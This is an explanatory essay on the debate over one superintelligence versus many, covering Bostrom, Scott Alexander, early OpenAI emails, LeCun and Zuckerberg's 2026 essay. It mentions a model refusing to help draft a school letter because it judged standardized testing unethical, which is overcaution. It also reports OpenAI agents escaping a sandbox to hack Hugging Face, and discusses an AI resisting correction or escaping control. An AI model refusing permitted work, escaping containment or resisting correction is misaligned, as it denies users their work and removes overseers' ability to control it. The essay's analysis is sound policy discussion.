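# One superintelligence or many: the case for putting advanced AI in everyone's hands, and the case against

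## What is the difference between one superintelligence and many?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It does not exist yet, but some of the largest technology companies are openly trying to build it. Much of the writing on its dangers asks whether anyone could control it. A separate question is how many superintelligences there should be, and who should direct them. One view is that the safest course is a single project, or a single authority over all projects, run with great care. Another is that billions of people should direct their own capable AI systems, which would check one another. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends the second view in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*.

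### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary, as Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) note in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, give two definitions, one in which the AI surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain and a much stronger one in which it surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters here because millions of people working together with ordinary AI might still outperform a machine that meets only the first definition, but probably not one that meets the second.

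Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that somebody intends for it, so we have to specify who that is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, which can easily conflict. Suppose a landlord's AI agent (a system that acts on its own to carry out a task) negotiates rent with a tenant's agent. Each can be perfectly aligned with its user while working against the other, and a city council might dislike the deal they reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates alignment from control, which means monitoring a finished system and stepping in when it misbehaves.

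An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. Whoever has the file of weights has the model. Many developers keep that file on their own servers and let customers send in requests. With open weights, the developer publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Meta did this in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, runs on a laptop or a single consumer graphics chip. "Open source" is a stricter label that also covers things like the code and training data, and many open-weight models don't qualify for it.

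A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) reports that a week later somebody had leaked them and anyone could download them.

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but building another data center costs billions, so a person may have the weights of a very large model and no machine that can run it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) repeats a standard list of reasons why controlling compute is an effective way to control AI: outsiders can detect it, owners can shut others out of it, regulators can count it, and its supply chain is concentrated.

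### One agency at the top, or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual word for the "one" side of the debate, "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

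That definition does not require AI. It covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth, because it could not overrule them.

Bostrom argues that a singleton need not be uniform or oppressive, though people tend to picture it that way. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. It might even be nearly invisible, with a superintelligent machine enforcing a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise leaving everyone alone.

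He also uses the word "agency" quite broadly. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together count as a singleton, even without a ruler. By the same reasoning, a billion separate AIs could form a singleton if they all ended up with the same goals.

"Superintelligence" therefore describes how capable a system is, and "singleton" describes who can overrule whom. The first superintelligence would create a singleton only if it gave its owner, or itself, what AI strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues define this as superiority great enough for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Experts disagree about whether that could happen. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance" school, which thinks the first developer would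 gain this advantage, and a "replacement" school, which expects AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others.

The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which multiple independent actors hold advanced AI and none can override the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, notes that such a world might arise by itself or because people chose it for safety. It is also harder to predict, since knowing what the one agency wants is roughly enough under a singleton, but with many agents one also has to know how they will treat each other.

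But a multipolar world could contain three rival laboratories with equally good models or a billion independent AIs. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an oligopoly of a few competing AIs from a "fully diluted" world with almost infinitely many. Game theory suits an oligopoly, since each player can watch the others and plan around them. A fully diluted world looks more like a market or an ecosystem, which economics and evolutionary theory are better suited to study. An argument that a fully diluted world is safe does very little to show that an oligopoly is.

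### Five meanings of "distributed"

Most people who favor many AIs say that they want AI "distributed", "decentralized" or "democratized". Seger and colleagues found four goals behind AI companies' use of the last term: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, or the power to make decisions about it. These goals can conflict. For example, a public vote to restrict access to a dangerous system would make governance more democratic but use less so.

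Engineers have the same trouble with "decentralized". In federated learning, phones or other devices each train a model on their own data and send updates to a central server, which combines them. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers often call this decentralized because the data stay on the devices, even though one server coordinates the training.

For the question of one superintelligence or many, at least five things can be distributed, and each can be concentrated while the others are not:

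- Developers: how many independent organizations train the most capable models.
- Owners of the weights: how many people hold a copy that they can run and alter without asking anyone.
- Owners of compute: how many parties control the machines that training and use require.
- Users: how many people can put the AI to work. By this measure AI had already spread widely by February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading systems every week.
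- Goals: whether the AIs pursue different ends, or all carry the same values from the same training.

A model can be trained at many computing sites and still be controlled by one company. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classifies its training as centralized coordination because one company ran the whole process. The paper contrasts it with INTELLECT-1, which was also trained at many sites, but by separate contributors who supplied their own compute.

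Now suppose a billion people all use personal agents that one company runs. Use of the technology is then about as widely distributed as that of any technology. A schoolteacher in Lagos and a banker in Zurich can both have an agent.

There is only one developer, however, and if it trains a flaw into the model, every agent built on that model inherits it. Because the weights sit on the company's servers, users can give their agents instructions but cannot inspect the model, alter it, or keep it if the company withdraws the service. The company also owns the compute and decides how to share it out. Meta, for instance, proposes a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, though winning bidders would have no say over how the machines are run.

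Goals are the difficult case. The agents appear to have a billion different ones, such as planning a wedding or fighting a parking fine, but they are all the same model with the same trained habits, and one company decides what they will refuse to do. Zuckerberg wants agents to share their user's values rather than Meta's, within what the essay calls "important legal and safety boundaries". In the one-company example, the company sets those boundaries for everyone, or at least decides how its agents will apply the law.

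So the arrangement has many users, but nearly everything else about it is concentrated in one company. That company is still not a singleton, because governments can tax and regulate it and customers can leave for a rival, if there is one. This case is simplified, since Meta's proposal also includes several competing laboratories and some open-weight releases.

If the same company publishes the weights of a model small enough to run on a laptop, there is still one developer, but the weights belong in practice to anyone who downloads them. People can run the model on their own computers and retrain it toward goals the company would never have allowed. The company can no longer switch off anyone's copy or repair every copy when someone discovers a fault.

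People can also benefit from an AI system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs that someone could easily use to design toxins. A few licensed researchers could run it under supervision while everyone who needed the resulting medicines received them. This arrangement would be concentrated in all five senses, but it might still do more for most people than a copy of the tool would.

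### What a singleton could do, and what it risks

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on coordination problems, in which every party would be better off if all held back, but any party that holds back alone loses out. Arms races are the clearest example, and he notes that they are costly even when no war follows. His other examples are a race to colonize space, which would use up shared resources, and evolutionary pressures that might push a population of competing beings toward a future nobody wants. A singleton could stop all of these because no one could defy it.

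A more surprising item on the list is that a singleton might prevent extreme inequality. Bostrom worries that one state, group or individual could gain a decisive technological lead, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else. The winner might then form a singleton anyway, on its own terms. A singleton that people had set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

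All of this assumes a good singleton. A ruler who can end an arms race may not want to share power afterwards, and the first disadvantage Bostrom lists is that the singleton could turn out to be bad. States can go bad too, but a bad singleton would take a whole civilization with it because, as he puts it, "all the eggs are in one basket."

He then argues that a world of separate states has ways of correcting a bad system that a singleton lacks. If one country adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and other states may intervene. Inventions made elsewhere can also reach it, and its reformers can copy better-run societies. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no societies outside it. Such a regime might also be permanent if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough to stop every internal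 challenge before it began. A singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but this depends on its being good to begin with.

These corrections are mostly slow, and they require the rest of the world to survive the original failure. They work well when a country stagnates, but they would do much less against an engineered disease that crossed every border in a month.

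*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* applies the point about error to AI. If a single system is going to take charge of everything, its makers get one attempt at aligning it. If there are many systems of roughly equal power, people can learn from mistakes with early ones and align later ones better. The essay gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align it without having seen it or anything like it, but developers later used trial and error on earlier models to find methods that worked reasonably well. The essay also concedes that competition among many AIs might gradually favor those that spend the least effort on helping humans.

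Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. He left open whether the result would be good.

### Rule by a few, and harm from many

Two fears drive the debate, and the first is rule by a few. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* about a race to superintelligence between the United States and China, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this fear reasonable, because superintelligence would add greatly to the means of coercion and manipulation, but adds that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. The few could be a government, a company or a handful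 of people within either. A single AI could also rule if it escaped its owners' control.

The other is harm from many AIs. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favors many AIs, acknowledges that the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberattack tools could let many actors launch attacks that threaten civilization. Harm can also occur without malice. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday night in San Francisco when three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own AIs overbook in response. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system does its job.

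Steps that reduce one risk can increase the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of merging all work on human-level AI into one project. The developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety to beat a rival, but whoever ran the project would have more power over everyone else.

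## Who first argued for many AIs, and what was the reply?

In December 2015, Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued that many AIs would be safer than one, as Mark Zuckerberg later did. They were then helping to found OpenAI, which began as a non-profit research laboratory. A detailed reply came within a week.

### OpenAI's case in 2015

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to say that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". The plan would have spread the use of AI widely but left its ownership in very few hands. A foundation would own the technology, and in unclear cases five people, including Altman and Musk, would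 decide how to use it for the good of the world. Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

An early draft of OpenAI's launch announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, describes a future with "many independent agents working with many different humans", cooperating rather than trying to control each other. OpenAI's final statement (2015) was vaguer. In the version on the company's site today, AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Copies from the week of the announcement, in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), end the second phrase with "as is possible safely", and most of the argument that followed was about the word "safely".

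Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that some people favored many AIs and others a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". Altman told Levy he wanted AI to be free for everyone, instead of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether OpenAI's work would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said that if a single dominant AI went wrong, or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it.

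This argument is already close to the one Zuckerberg made in August 2026. It assumes that the AIs will do what their users want, and that the good majority can react before a bad actor does irreparable damage.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on December 17, 2015, in *Should AI Be Open?* The post begins with a parable set in 1920, in which some far-sighted people worry that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. Uranium is scarce enough for one country to corner the supply, so they look for a bomb that needs none, and they find one that anybody can make from the parts of a Model T engine. However, a bomb with any mistake in it usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. They mail instructions to every household in the world so that no country can monopolize atomic weapons, and within a week both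 hemispheres are destroyed.

Nobody in the story has to be evil. The inventors worried about who would own the weapon and ignored whether the owners could handle it. Alexander thought OpenAI was making the same mistake by worrying about Dr. Evil. A villain could use a superintelligence for his own ends only if somebody had worked out how to control one, and Alexander said that in that case he would "cry tears of joy and declare victory".

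He proposed a race between two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral ignores the danger and wants only to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes along, the most careless person in the world can decide when the AI is switched on, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it on his own supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing.

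Alexander granted that openness would have a benefit if progress were slow and AIs were easy to control, though he doubted both conditions. Under those conditions, there would be many roughly equal AIs, and sharing them would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only one.

He feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in weeks. He pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons, because a small difference in brains made an enormous difference in power. If the basic principles of intelligence are the hard part, he reasoned, researchers who discover them may reach superintelligence mostly by adding hardware. There would then be hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody "has" in any meaningful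 sense, so it would not matter how many people had received a copy.

He illustrated the problem of control with Google Maps, which still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can fix a map, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being fixed, since it would be pursuing the goal it had rather than the one they meant to give it. Tests on a weak version might also reveal little about a strong one, which would have many more ways to cause trouble.

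The essay is weakest on the danger that OpenAI wanted to prevent. Alexander noted that Microsoft had once seemed about to take over the internet before competitors overtook it. He expected the government to step in well before any company became as powerful as the state. If AI advanced too fast for the government to react, he thought the hard takeoff was the real problem anyway. But he said little about what would happen if the government itself seized power. He also thought that even a world run by Google was not on the same scale as human extinction. That may be right, but a permanent dictatorship would be much worse than a software monopoly.

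The parable is also misleading about who can build the bomb. Its bomb is made from a car engine, while Dr. Amoral needs a supercomputer. That limits the race to fairly rich Dr. Amorals, which is little comfort if there are several of them.

### Bostrom on the short and long term

Nick Bostrom examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017). He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought openness was good on balance in the short term, because more people can use code once it is public and faster progress should bring large benefits, such as fewer road deaths. He took military uses, surveillance and unemployment seriously, but did not think they outweighed the gains.

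He separated two long-term problems. What he called the control problem is how to align very advanced AI with its designers' intentions. The political problem is how to get whoever holds such AI to use it for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem harder because it brings competitors closer together. Suppose a developer has a working AI but needs another six months to build and test its safety controls. A year's lead would let it do that work and still come first, but with only a month's lead it has to skip the work or let someone less careful overtake it. A developer with a short lead faces the same choice if a safety method makes its AI run a hundred times slower. This is a better argument than the race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral because it holds even if AI doesn't leap ahead overnight, as long as the lead is shorter than the safety work and the prize for coming first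 is large.

Bostrom accepted Musk's main point about the political problem, that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, however, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, which would tend to preserve the existing distribution of wealth and power. But if hardware is already plentiful and only one last idea is missing, openness could help a tiny group find that idea and monopolize AI.

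He especially doubted Altman's claim that many AIs would hold back a bad one. He observed that competition among modern humans did very little to protect the other hominid species. AIs built from the same published code might also all have the same flaw, so openness could increase the number of AIs while reducing their variety. If a balance among many AIs did help, a single developer might be better placed to create them all and keep them evenly matched, though its AIs might also be too similar.

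Bostrom's verdict depends on whose interests count. For people alive today, faster progress is a major benefit, since superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. If future generations count equally, avoiding a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects matters most, and he tentatively judged that a tighter race made one more likely. He had no such reservations about sharing safety methods, and he welcomed openness about a project's goals. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement within the AI safety community over this caution about sharing code, and thought the fear of concentrating power was justified.

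Bostrom also considered whether a laboratory could share its work openly at first and stop later. Early discoveries would probably spread anyway, so publishing them would make little difference. But a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not really committed to sharing anything.

### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's leaders had privately chosen this course by then. On January 2, 2016, an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour.

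Sutskever accepted the argument that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe one. As OpenAI got closer to its goal, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was a good way to recruit people for the time being, and Musk answered "Yup."

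Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, but he left out an exception for safety. A few weeks before the launch, he had planned bylaws that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes answers that Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted for a magazine's fact-checker in March 2016 and copied to Musk. Brockman still thought that many agents of about equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check", but he added that OpenAI did not have all the answers and might hold back dangerous technology.

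On a later mission page, written when it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI promised to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) "as widely and evenly" as possible, whereas its original statement had promised to distribute the AI itself. In 2024 Musk, who had left in 2018, sued OpenAI. His complaint called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing Sutskever's email and said that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It pointed to a free version of its product that hundreds of millions of people were using.

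The same statement gives another reason for the change. In early 2017 the founders realized that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise as a non-profit. A company that has to repay investors has a reason to keep its best models private. It is hard to tell how much of the change was about safety rather than money.

### The argument reaches Meta

Zuckerberg started out on the other side of this debate, or at least uninterested in it. In 2016 he called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". When a reporter asked Musk for a response, he wrote that the power of AI had to be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person, and that he had helped create OpenAI for this reason.

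Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, was one of the strongest advocates for openness inside the company. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he later told Levy that Meta's leaders had argued every week about whether to release the Llama 2 language model openly, until Zuckerberg decided to do so.

LeCun's main worry, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, is that if AI stays locked up for security reasons, a few companies will control everything people read and learn. Unlike Musk's fear of someone with a superpower, this concern applies even to ordinary chatbots.

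LeCun gave a new version of Altman's answer on safety. He said AI systems have no drive to dominate, because people set their goals, and if somebody builds a bad one it will be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, good AIs doing the job of police. The interviewer, Perrigo, objected that police have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, even though their police have that legal monopoly. But the comparison seems to support Perrigo's objection more than LeCun's reply. Police can usually deal with an armed criminal because they are better armed and organized. LeCun's argument likewise depends on the good AIs being smarter than the bad ones, whereas Brockman had relied on AIs of about the same ability.

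Zuckerberg took this further in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published with the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He compared open AI to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its proprietary rivals, and explained that Meta could afford to give models away because it did not make its living by selling access to them. He argued that outside scrutiny makes open models less likely to cause accidental harm. He also argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can prevent deliberate harm by using their greater compute to check bad actors who have less. This is a more plausible defense than trusting that most people are good, but it fails if those with the most compute are themselves bad actors. Bostrom had warned that openness would give the advantage to whoever had the most compute.

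A year later, in Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg shifted his emphasis to personal freedom and purpose. He promised everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. By contrast, he said, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". He did not claim in the letter that people's AIs would check one another, an idea he returned to in August 2026. He also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A person can have a personal superintelligence without having its weights, so his proposal was fairly close to what OpenAI had been offering in 2024.

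LeCun has left Meta, a move he announced in late 2025, and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. AMI Labs aims to build AI that understands the physical world (Smith, 2025). *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs and a professor at New York University.

He still argues for openness. In a speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said people need a variety of AI assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. He is promoting Project Tapestry, in which countries and institutions would use federated learning to train one open model together. Each could then adapt it to its own language and values. People would have much more choice of assistant, but all the assistants would share a common base, so Bostrom's worry about a shared flaw would apply.

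LeCun compares limits on access to AI with attempts to restrict the printing press. The comparison fits a chatbot that passes on what people have already written better than it fits agents, which can act without anyone reading their output first. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what they were asked to do, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

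### Slow progress and easy control since 2015

Slow progress has held up better than easy control, the other of Alexander's two conditions. He imagined an AI that was as smart as a cow on January 1 and building a ring around the sun by February 1, and nothing like that has happened. Eleven years later there are several competing developers, and engineers have been able to learn from the mistakes of each generation. Still, progress has not been very slow, and this could still change, since Zuckerberg was already reporting glimpses of AI improving itself in his 2025 letter. The case for easy control is less well supported. Today's models mostly do what people ask, which is better than Alexander feared, but he was worried about much more powerful ones, and the Hugging Face incident shows that even current agents can escape. LeCun may well be right that better sandboxes would have stopped them,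 but he also says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If those labs can't build a good sandbox, it seems unlikely that everyone who downloads a powerful open model could.

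## What does Mark Zuckerberg argue?

Altman, Brockman and LeCun defended the idea of many AIs mostly in short answers to journalists, but Zuckerberg wrote about it at length. He published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal on July 28, 2026, and interviews with him appeared that week in the Journal, the New York Times and the Financial Times. On August 10, Meta published the full version, *The Future is for Everyone*, which is about 6,500 words long. Heath (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* that Zuckerberg wrote the long version before the op-ed. He released it when he did because Meta thought it was close to having much stronger models, and he wanted people to know his values first.

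His main opponents are rival laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic want stricter oversight of the most powerful systems, according to Quartz (2026), while Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Elon Musk have championed open weights. Zuckerberg said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

### The argument in six steps

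Zuckerberg does not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have conflicting interests and values, and there is no single objective answer to what makes a good life.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', however well its makers designed it, so it could not be good for everyone.
3. If a few people, companies or governments hold the power of superintelligence, or if the AI itself holds it, everyone else will be worse off.
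4. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democracies and markets.
5. If everybody can direct a superintelligence, these checks will keep working, because nobody will be strong enough to override everyone else.
6. Therefore safety comes from a balance of power that favors individuals, and the way to get it is to distribute superintelligence widely.

Zuckerberg uses his claims about values to answer what he calls the conventional view, that engineers with enough time could perfect the technology and produce one benevolent superintelligence. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) reports that he told the New York Times it was "literally impossible" for one system to be aligned with everyone at once. But a system could disappoint half its users on every contested question and still keep all of them safe. To show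 that a single superintelligence would be dangerous, Zuckerberg also needs his claim about power, which he says has nothing to do with technology. His evidence is that, historically, trusting an absolute ruler to be enlightened enough to look after everyone has turned out badly.

Zuckerberg also assumes that superintelligence will arrive. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote in his op-ed that the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence, rather than whether it will exist. He considers whether few or many should hold it, but not the possibility that the world decides against building it.

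Zuckerberg also says that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, and that if those labs lead, institutions will gain power at the expense of ordinary people. He says Meta is the company that mainly builds for individuals, a claim that serves Meta's interests but could still be true.

### Three thought experiments

Zuckerberg argues for wide distribution with three thought experiments. In the first, one person has a superintelligent lawyer and can win in court even when wrong on the merits. Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has far more skill and money.

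He then imagines one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity, who could break into almost any technical system. If everyone had one, he says, the AIs would harden and update every system, making them all more secure than they are now. Last, he imagines a single business with superintelligence, which would outcompete all others. He expects that if everyone had it, there would be more invention and more widely shared prosperity.

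In all three, a capability is harmful if only one party has it but beneficial if all parties do. "Beneficial" here means better than the present, which is a stronger claim than saying it is better than a monopoly.

The unstated premise is that equal access cancels advantage. It is most convincing for the lawyers, because if both sides in a trial have equally brilliant ones, skill matters less and the facts matter more. However, two superintelligent lawyers may not be equally good. Meta plans to auction extra compute, and a landlord who buys a lot of it could have his AI test a thousand times as many arguments as his tenant's free version. The tenant might still be better off than today, when she may have no lawyer at all, but the landlord would keep an advantage.

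Cybersecurity needs a different argument because there is no judge, and an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to fix all of them. Giving both sides the same AI would not obviously produce a draw. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning roughly that someone can prove it has no exploitable flaws of a given kind. If he is right, defenders eventually win because there are only so many weaknesses to fix, and it doesn't matter much that attackers have the same AI.

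In business, rivals only need to be close enough that customers can switch, and courts and regulators have to stop them from cheating or colluding. Zuckerberg also makes an economic argument to answer fears about jobs. He argues that compute will always be finite, so any compute used to automate an existing job can't be used to invent something new. If people can invent things that are valuable enough, it will make more sense to use the compute for that. He expects more companies, but smaller ones, and more employment over time. He concedes that the transition will be much harder if the labs that focus on automating office work take the lead.

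The thought experiments compare one owner with universal ownership and leave out the options in between, such as giving hospitals, software maintainers and security firms a new model a few months before the public. They are strong arguments against a monopoly but much weaker ones against a staged release.

### Misuse

Zuckerberg argues that defenders must always have more power and resources than the criminals and terrorists they hold in check, so his answer to this threat does not rely on equal access. In a free society, he writes, people have tools they can use for harm, but law enforcement and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. As he did in 2024, he expects defenders to have more compute than attackers, and he adds that defenders will sometimes have better models too.

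This is his most important concession. If it is right, a world where everyone has the same AI is not safe enough, and somebody has to make sure defenders get and keep the advantage.

He still opposes limits on what individuals can do with AI. He argues that the owners of countless small websites, clinics and local utilities need strong AI to secure them, because no government agency will ever get around to protecting this "long tail" of systems. He also points out that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws, and that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident. If he means the July attack by OpenAI's agents, the incident supports both sides, since models anyone could download helped repair the damage done by a closed lab's AI after it escaped.

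Zuckerberg is less confident about biology, and he offers no thought experiment about everyone having superintelligence in that field. The Washington Examiner reports that he said in the op-ed that governments and other institutions should coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly to deal with such threats. In the longer essay, he asks for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants the government to control physical materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge, and to approve new treatments faster. He also says labs should keep working to make their models less dangerous.

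Zuckerberg says the strategy should change if harmful cases begin to appear. That is sensible for most crimes, because the first few cases are usually small enough to learn from, but the first attack with an engineered disease might be catastrophic.

### Tyranny and American leadership

Zuckerberg's argument about government tyranny borrows from the theory of liberal democracy, in which people start with all rights and agree to give up some for the common good. He thinks access to superintelligence should work the same way, with restrictions only when they are "truly required". Governments would still need strong AI to enforce the law and protect the country, so he wants labs to work closely with them, but he opposes making the public wait while the government decides.

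His position on other countries is quite different. He wants the United States and its allies to lead, and he supports the export controls that keep advanced chips from foreign labs. He thinks even a two-month lead is extremely valuable because competitors copy innovations within months. He also thinks a one-month delay to American releases could add significant risk. In the interview with the Financial Times, he opposed a US ban on Chinese models and argued that America should instead fix whatever is holding back its own, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026).

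Zuckerberg is closer to his rivals than his language suggests. He told the New York Times that tight control of AI development would be like "abandoning our values". *Zuckerberg Criticizes AI Rivals for Tight Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed three priorities the same week: keeping powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, stopping the large-scale copying of models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He and Zuckerberg agree about chips. Zuckerberg also concedes that taking extra time to reduce new risks may be safer if American labs get more than a few months ahead.

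PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay, and the phrase doesn't always mean the same thing. Zuckerberg wants litigants to be about equal, but he wants police to be stronger than criminals, individuals stronger than institutions, and America stronger than China. These aims can be consistent, since a police force can overpower any one gang and still be weaker than the public as a whole. But most of them require a particular side to be stronger, and distributing AI widely does not by itself determine which side that is.

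### Losing control of the AI itself

Zuckerberg gives a similar answer to the fear that AI will escape human control. He argues that agents with different goals would compete with and check one another, as people do in an economy, and that having several frontier labs whose models have different values would strengthen this balance.

Zuckerberg wants alignment to mean that agents share their users' goals. He says most labs instead use it to enforce their own values, and gives the example of a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardized testing unethical. He argues that people will not trust important tasks to an agent that works against them, so companies will have to solve this problem to win customers. He even says that adoption by billions of people would show that they had solved it. In September, when Altman,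 Amodei and Musk were calling for AI development to be paced, he again pointed to commercial incentives, replying that markets already give companies good reason to keep their products under control, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026).

Zuckerberg says the most dangerous course, in terms of control, is for a leading lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself. If its private model is far ahead of all others, nobody outside has an AI good enough to notice what the lab is doing or to stop it. He does not accept safety as an excuse, because a lab's good intentions do not give outsiders any way to check it. By this standard, a lab that withholds a model out of caution may be more dangerous than one that sells it.

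Zuckerberg objects to capabilities that exist only inside the lab, which is different from objecting to private weights. The Next Web notes that Meta released its own flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Because customers could use it, it would not be an example of the danger he describes.

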